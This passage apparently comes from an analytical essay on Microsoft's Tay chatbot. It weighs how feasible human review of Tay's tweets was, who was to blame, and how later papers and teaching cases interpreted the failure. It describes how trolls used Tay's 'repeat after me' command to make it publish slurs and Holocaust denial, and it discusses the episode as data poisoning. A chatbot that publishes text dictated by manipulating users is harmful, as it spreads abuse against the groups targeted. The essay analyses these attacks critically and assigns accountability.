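Azhar also proposed that staff moderate Tay by hand for the first few days, even if that slowed its replies. Miller and colleagues called human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, the minimum that professional practice required. They claimed it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded. Monitoring could do this only if reviewers read each tweet before Tay posted it. Microsoft deleted offensive tweets after they were posted, but users had already taken screenshots.

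Reviewing Tay's tweets would have taken considerable work. If a reviewer needed 10 seconds to read each tweet and the message it answered, checking one minute's output, which averaged 100 tweets, would have taken 1,000 seconds. Microsoft would have needed about 17 people working at once, without breaks, for the whole 16 hours, or some 267 hours of work. At 30 seconds a tweet, it would have needed 50 people. Busy periods would have required more in either case.

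Dubbin could never have done this for Olivia Taters. He deleted bad tweets by hand and kept adjusting the bot, which he described as "policing at a small scale". He was amazed that anyone would let a bot tweet "ten thousand times an hour". Tay averaged closer to 6,000, but his point stands. But Microsoft could easily have found 17 people, or 34 in two shifts, for the first day of a product it hoped millions would use.

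Microsoft could also have reduced the work of reviewing tweets. One person taking 10 seconds a tweet could approve six a minute, or 5,760 over 16 hours, so one reviewer could have checked every tweet if Tay had sent 6% as many. Alternatively, a filter could have held back only suspicious tweets for review. If it had held back one in 20, the reviewer would have had five a minute to read, just within one person's capacity. This would have stopped the obviously harmful tweets, though some in ordinary language would have got through.

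None of these measures was new or technically difficult. Together, a check on outgoing text, a slower bot and a few reviewers would probably have prevented most of what made Tay notorious, though they would not have made it harmless.

### Blaming the users

The people who attacked Tay did so deliberately, choosing the words, sharing instructions and circulating the results. In a comment on the coverage, Santa Clara University complained that many stories ignored this sabotage and treated the bot as a reflection of how people talk online.

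The lawyer Matt Scherer had the opposite impression. In *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), he wrote that the media had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay and had paid too little attention to its designers. Neither side counted the stories, and they may have noticed different features of the same coverage. A headline saying that Twitter corrupted a chatbot, for example, blames users in general without mentioning the organised group or the company.

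Scherer saw reasons to be lenient with designers. Rules of politeness depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time, so nobody could program them all in advance. Limits that stop a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones. A notice asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would hardly have deterred trolls.

But Scherer found it harder to put most of the blame on the people a system learns from. It may be impossible to trace where the system learned something. If it drew on thousands of small contributions, holding any one contributor legally responsible seems unfair. Some people may also teach it something bad by accident, or without knowing it is observing them. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems against corruption. He thought this duty would be difficult to enforce when many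 people in different places build the parts of a system and its workings are secret.

These difficulties matter less for Tay than for the systems that worried Scherer. Anyone who read a full "repeat after me" exchange could see which account had supplied the words, and the users who dictated Nazi slogans clearly meant to do it.

Champandard defended bot makers on other grounds. In a tweet quoted by Bryson, he wrote that blaming them for such interactions would halt progress in creative AI, and that "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" Bryson, an AI researcher, answered that Photoshop is a tool for making things, whereas Tay was something Microsoft had made. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of buyers had built abusive ones, she argued, it would make sense to condemn those buyers. But Tay was a single bot that the company ran itself and invited the public to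 talk to, so Bryson considered it "strictly Microsoft's creation and responsibility". She praised the company for accepting that responsibility in its apology.

"Strictly" is too strong if it means that the users bear no blame. Miller and colleagues held that everyone who trains or deploys such a program shares the duty to avoid harm, and the users who fed Tay abuse were at least trying to train it. If someone dictates a slur and a company publishes it without checking, the speaker is responsible for choosing the word and the company for publishing it, and blaming one doesn't excuse the other. Lee described an attack and took full responsibility in the same passage of his apology.

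Microsoft's share of the blame differs from tweet to tweet. For tweets that users dictated, both Microsoft and the user were at fault. But nobody dictated the remarks about Ricky Gervais and Taylor Swift. Microsoft alone is responsible for those unless Tay had learned them from trolls, and there is no good evidence that it had.

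## How later accounts used the essay

At least seven later pieces about Tay quoted, cited or linked to Sinders's essay, the most recent in 2019. Three quoted it, all from the paragraph where she calls it a design flaw that a bot "can be taught to be racist". Other writers blamed Microsoft's design without mentioning her. Some did so on the day she published or the day before, so writers who agreed with her had not necessarily read her essay.

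### The first week

In March 2016, the software company Postlight published a round-up of reactions to Tay, which is available on Ftrain. The round-up's author introduced a paragraph from Sinders's essay as the view that Tay was a "fundamental design failure" that Microsoft could have foreseen. The paragraph doesn't mention foresight, but the description is fair because Sinders was arguing from Twitter's known history of harassment.

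The round-up also quoted Ben Brown, who ran a bot company. He asked why Tay could learn from unfiltered tweets, why it could post without a person checking, and why it had no filter to stop it from discussing Hitler. His questions are more specific than Sinders's paragraph, but he took a kinder view of Microsoft than she did, guessing that its staff would never have imagined people training Tay to say such things.

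Alexis Lloyd, also quoted there, thought that bots imitating people were a passing phase, like early software that copied the look of physical objects. Lloyd expected people to settle for programs "as smart as a bot". Sinders's paragraph does not discuss Tay's teenage persona. A bot without that persona would still have posted the slurs users dictated to it, but nobody could have presented them as the opinions of a 19-year-old.

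The round-up assumed that Tay stored users' phrases and repeated them to other people. When asked which database it used, Tay had replied, "Talking with humans is my only way to learn", but a chatbot's remark about itself is weak evidence of how it works.

Glance, writing in The Conversation, a site where academics comment on the news, recommended Sinders's essay as "a good explanation". Glance also thought the problem was "a sociological and philosophical one", whereas Lee had treated Tay as a technical fault that needed a technical fix. In Glance's view, the developers did not understand the communities they were releasing Tay into, and Tay tweeted that feminists should "all die and burn in hell" without understanding its own words or knowing what a feminist was.

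This changes the argument, because Sinders blamed decisions about one product, which a more careful company could have made differently. If the cause is that chatbots don't understand language, every chatbot of that period had the same problem, and Microsoft's particular choices matter less. But a program can be fairly safe without understanding anything. A few lines of code stopped the worst jokes made by Kazemi's Two Headlines, even though the program didn't understand gender.

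### A study of what people said about Tay

The fullest scholarly use of the essay came later that year, when Neff and Nagy (2016) quoted the whole "design flaw" passage in *Talking to Bots*. They used it mainly for its point about the platform, as an example of critics who derided the decision to release Tay on Twitter. Like Ftrain, they reprinted Sinders's mistaken claim that Tay talked to people "only on Twitter" without correcting it.

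Neff and Nagy, who study communication, wanted to know how ordinary users understood Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about its behaviour and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and then compared their impressions.

Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some people saw it as a victim, a naive program that humanity, Twitter or millennials had corrupted. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy did not report how many tweets fell into each group, so the study can't show which was more common.

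Sinders blamed Microsoft's design decisions, which hardly feature in either reaction. People who pitied Tay blamed its users, and people who feared it blamed technology in general. Her view may have been unusual outside designers and bot makers, although sorting the tweets into two themes could also have hidden some that shared it.

Neff and Nagy were satisfied with neither explanation. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for cases in which a person and a program produce an action together. The user acts through the program, and the program affects what the user can do. They supported this with the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot with code similar to Tay's that was sociable in China. They concluded that a bot's behaviour depends on its users, its setting and what people imagine it to be, as well as on what its designers built.

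Sinders held Microsoft responsible for Tay's tweets ("that's on you"), but its responsibility is less obvious if users and software produced them together. Neff and Nagy asked who was to blame but did not settle the question.

Bryson had already met a stronger version of this idea at a symposium that spring, where Tony Veale, who makes Twitter bots, insisted that anyone who held him responsible for them did not understand agency. Bryson replied that moral agency is a "minuscule subset of agency". Many things act on the world without being answerable for what they do. So Neff and Nagy's account of how Tay's tweets came about is compatible with Sinders's view of who should answer for them.

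### Tay as failed crowdsourcing

The two student cases from Harvard treat Tay as a failure of crowdsourcing, in which many outsiders each do a small part of a job. Here the job was to supply conversation for training the bot.

The case subtitled "Crowdsourcing a PR Nightmare", published by Harvard, cites Sinders for Tay's two weaknesses, the "repeat after me" command and the poor filtering of what it learned. The student who wrote the case then asks why Microsoft failed to get productive contributions from its crowd, and compares the company with Weathernews, which collects weather reports from the public. Weathernews charged people to contribute, which put off troublemakers, and gave them the shared purpose of warning others about bad weather and earthquakes. Microsoft offered Tay as entertainment, and trolls used it that way. The student suggests presenting Tay as a project to advance AI,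 even if fewer people took part.

The comparison is useful for understanding motives, but it describes users differently than Sinders does. Sinders expected people to test a new machine and wanted Microsoft to design for that. In the student's version, users are contributors who failed to do their job, and the people Tay insulted barely appear. A reader who commented on the case came closer to Sinders's demand for better testing, arguing that Microsoft should have paid its teenage Xbox players to break the bot before release.

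The other case, "TayTweets with Trolls", also from Harvard, links to the essay but credits its point about users testing AI systems only to "commentators". It adds that Twitter was a bad place for this because trolls had an audience there. The student who wrote it proposed letting Tay learn only from private messages, so that trolls would get no public reward. Other suggestions were to train Tay first on popular accounts that matched its persona, and to have people mark which conversations were suitable for learning.

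All three measures deal with what Tay learned, so none would have stopped users from dictating to it. The student also wanted Microsoft to blacklist Gamergate, though Tay seems to have had a prepared reply about it by the end of its run.

### A wider meaning of "design flaw"

The 2019 essay republished by New America relies on Sinders more than any other later account does. It cites her on Tay's prepared answers about Eric Garner and quotes her line about a design flaw, then sets out to explain Tay as "a series of design flaws".

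When someone asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up". According to New America, Tay could recognise "the Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with other words it had processed, but had no understanding of the event or why denying it matters. Headlines that called the bot a neo-Nazi therefore implied a more coherent ideology than it had.

From this the essay draws three pieces of advice:

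- Developers should examine the historical data a system learns from, and companies should let outsiders examine it too.
- They should consider where the system will operate and who could get hurt. A chatbot on Twitter carries one set of risks, and automated suicide-prevention messages on social media would carry far more serious ones.
- They should ask whether the patterns a system has learned are ones that anybody wants to continue. Tay had joined in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, which matched what people already did on Twitter but not what Microsoft wanted.

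Only the second of these is close to the paragraph it quotes. The demand for access to training data is a good addition, because outsiders could have settled much of the argument over Tay's learning if Microsoft had released its data. Oddly, the footnote cites Ars Technica for Twitter's history of abuse, which is central to the quoted paragraph.

The essay also wrongly calls Sinders a "professor of computer science", although Glance had described her job more or less correctly three years earlier. The mistake makes her paragraph look like a technical judgement on how Tay learned. She was writing as a designer who had studied harassment, and her subject was where and how Microsoft had released a product.

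### Whom the newspapers blamed

In March 2016, Scherer and Santa Clara University had opposite impressions of whether the press was blaming Tay's users too much or too little. For their 2019 paper *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona examined 56 stories from 13 online newspapers, six in Spanish and seven in English. Three people coded each story for who had caused the failure and whom it had harmed, and their codings agreed closely.

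Forty percent of the stories blamed Twitter users and 17% blamed Microsoft. A third treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed. Only 12% counted women or ethnic and religious groups among those harmed, although they were the people Tay had insulted. Twenty-one percent repeated remarks about the future of AI from a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

These figures support Scherer, with some reservations. The researchers chose newspapers that were widely read or influential in Spain, and the period they give, April to November 2016, would leave out the first week of coverage. A story can also name trolls as the culprits and still criticise the company. Scherer noticed that most of the stories behind the headlines stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the attack.

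Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues don't cite Sinders, but they reach a similar conclusion by separating two ideas that she treated as one. They assign responsibility for Tay's behaviour to everyone who took part, including users and designers, but assign accountability, the duty to explain and justify what happened, only to those who developed the bot and put it on Twitter. On this view, users must answer for their own messages but not for Tay's. The distinction works well for the replies Tay composed, but it is harder to apply to tweets that users dictated, because the user's message and Tay's were the same words.

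### Agreement without citation

Zoe Quinn made the central point of the design argument before Sinders or at about the same time, tweeting that any designer or engineer not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. Neff and Nagy date the tweet to 23 March, while Fortune (2016) dates it to 24 March, the day of Sinders's essay. Quinn also blamed "content neutral algorithms", meaning software that treats all material alike. On 24 March the reporter Ethan Chiel wrote that Tay was "on Microsoft too" and that a number of designers, writers and bot makers had already pointed this out.

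New America quotes both Sinders and Quinn. Quinn's sentence is easier to apply because it gives designers a question to ask before release, much like Shirky's exercise, and it doesn't depend on whether Tay learned anything.

Of the later papers, *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2020), by Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, is the closest to Sinders's position. They blamed "design flaws and social vulnerabilities" for Tay's failure, faulted Microsoft for letting Tay learn without a filter, and called the choice of platform one of management's most crucial decisions. They thought Tay might have done better on a moderated site for programmers, such as GitHub or Stack Overflow, or on Twitter after Twitter changed its system in 2018 to act against abusive accounts.

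The suggestion about programmers' sites is weak. A bot that answers coding questions would be a different product, and Microsoft would learn little from it about casual conversation. The point about timing is better, because Microsoft released Tay a year after Twitter's chief executive admitted that the company dealt badly with abuse.

Rivas and colleagues do not cite Sinders. They cite Neff and Nagy, who quote her, but for a different claim, that Tay saved every conversation in a database and retrained itself on each one. Rivas and colleagues present this guess about how Tay learned as fact, although Neff and Nagy had expressly said that they were not trying to show Tay's inner workings.

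*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also concludes that Tay was badly designed, but uses a checklist that rates a system's risks. Tay scores two for autonomy, because it talked freely to users and could pick up their speech patterns, and zero for its ability to escape control, because it could only produce text. Under the checklist, the autonomy score is high enough that Microsoft should have consulted an ethics board. The paper acknowledges that Tay had scripted answers on controversial topics, but faults Microsoft for having too few people watching to notice hate speech before the public did.

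### Tay as a problem of learning or security

Other accounts blame the way machines learn rather than Microsoft's product decisions. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) argues, in terms similar to Glance's, that Tay's algorithms could associate patterns but could not give the bot "an epistemology", a way of judging what is true.

As further evidence, the paper reports that Microsoft released a "patched" Tay on 30 March and that the same behaviour returned. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also describe a renewed version that behaved even worse. But Microsoft said it had put Tay online by mistake during testing, and Tay spent most of its return stuck in a loop, so the return is not good evidence that no simple repair could work.

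*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) uses Tay as an example of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it. The paper is about systems that serve several people at once, and it identifies three problems with Tay. Users knew they were training a system and could manipulate it. Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment. Users also wanted different things, which gave pranksters a reason to exaggerate.

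A simple example shows why exaggeration would work. Suppose a bot sets its level of offensiveness, from 0 to 10, to the average of what 100 users feed it. If 90 users feed it 0 and the other ten feed it 3, the level those ten want, the average is 0.3. If the ten feed it 10 instead, the average rises to 1, making the bot more than three times as offensive. Whether anything like this happened to Tay depends on whether it pooled what users told it, which Microsoft never disclosed.

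Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for deliberately feeding a learning system bad examples to change how it behaves. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) describes Tay as a case of it. According to the paper, malicious users flooded Tay with offensive language, and Tay lacked safeguards against poisoned data. The paper cites a single news article on Tay and does not cite Sinders.

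The label "poisoning" fits at most part of what happened. Poisoning changes how a system later behaves towards other people, but dictating words to Tay may not have changed it at all. Tallam partly agrees with Sinders, since Microsoft was responsible for providing the missing safeguards, but the label suggests an unusual attack when users had mostly used a command that worked as intended.

The University of Texas case from Ethics Unwrapped uses Tay to teach students about trust in AI. It starts from the premise that "Microsoft's intentions were good", describes how trolls manipulated Tay, and quotes Lee's apology at length. It then asks students whether they can trust developers, regulators and other users, and whether it is reasonable to expect designers to do their best to prevent harm. Its bibliography does not include Sinders. The subtitle of the Spanish version, *IA y confianza* (2025),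 means "Tay's betrayal", which puts the blame on the bot.

Students who rely on this case will read Lee's account of Microsoft's precautions but won't learn about the prepared answers on Eric Garner or Twitter's history of harassment. Sinders and New America used those two facts to argue that Microsoft should have known better.
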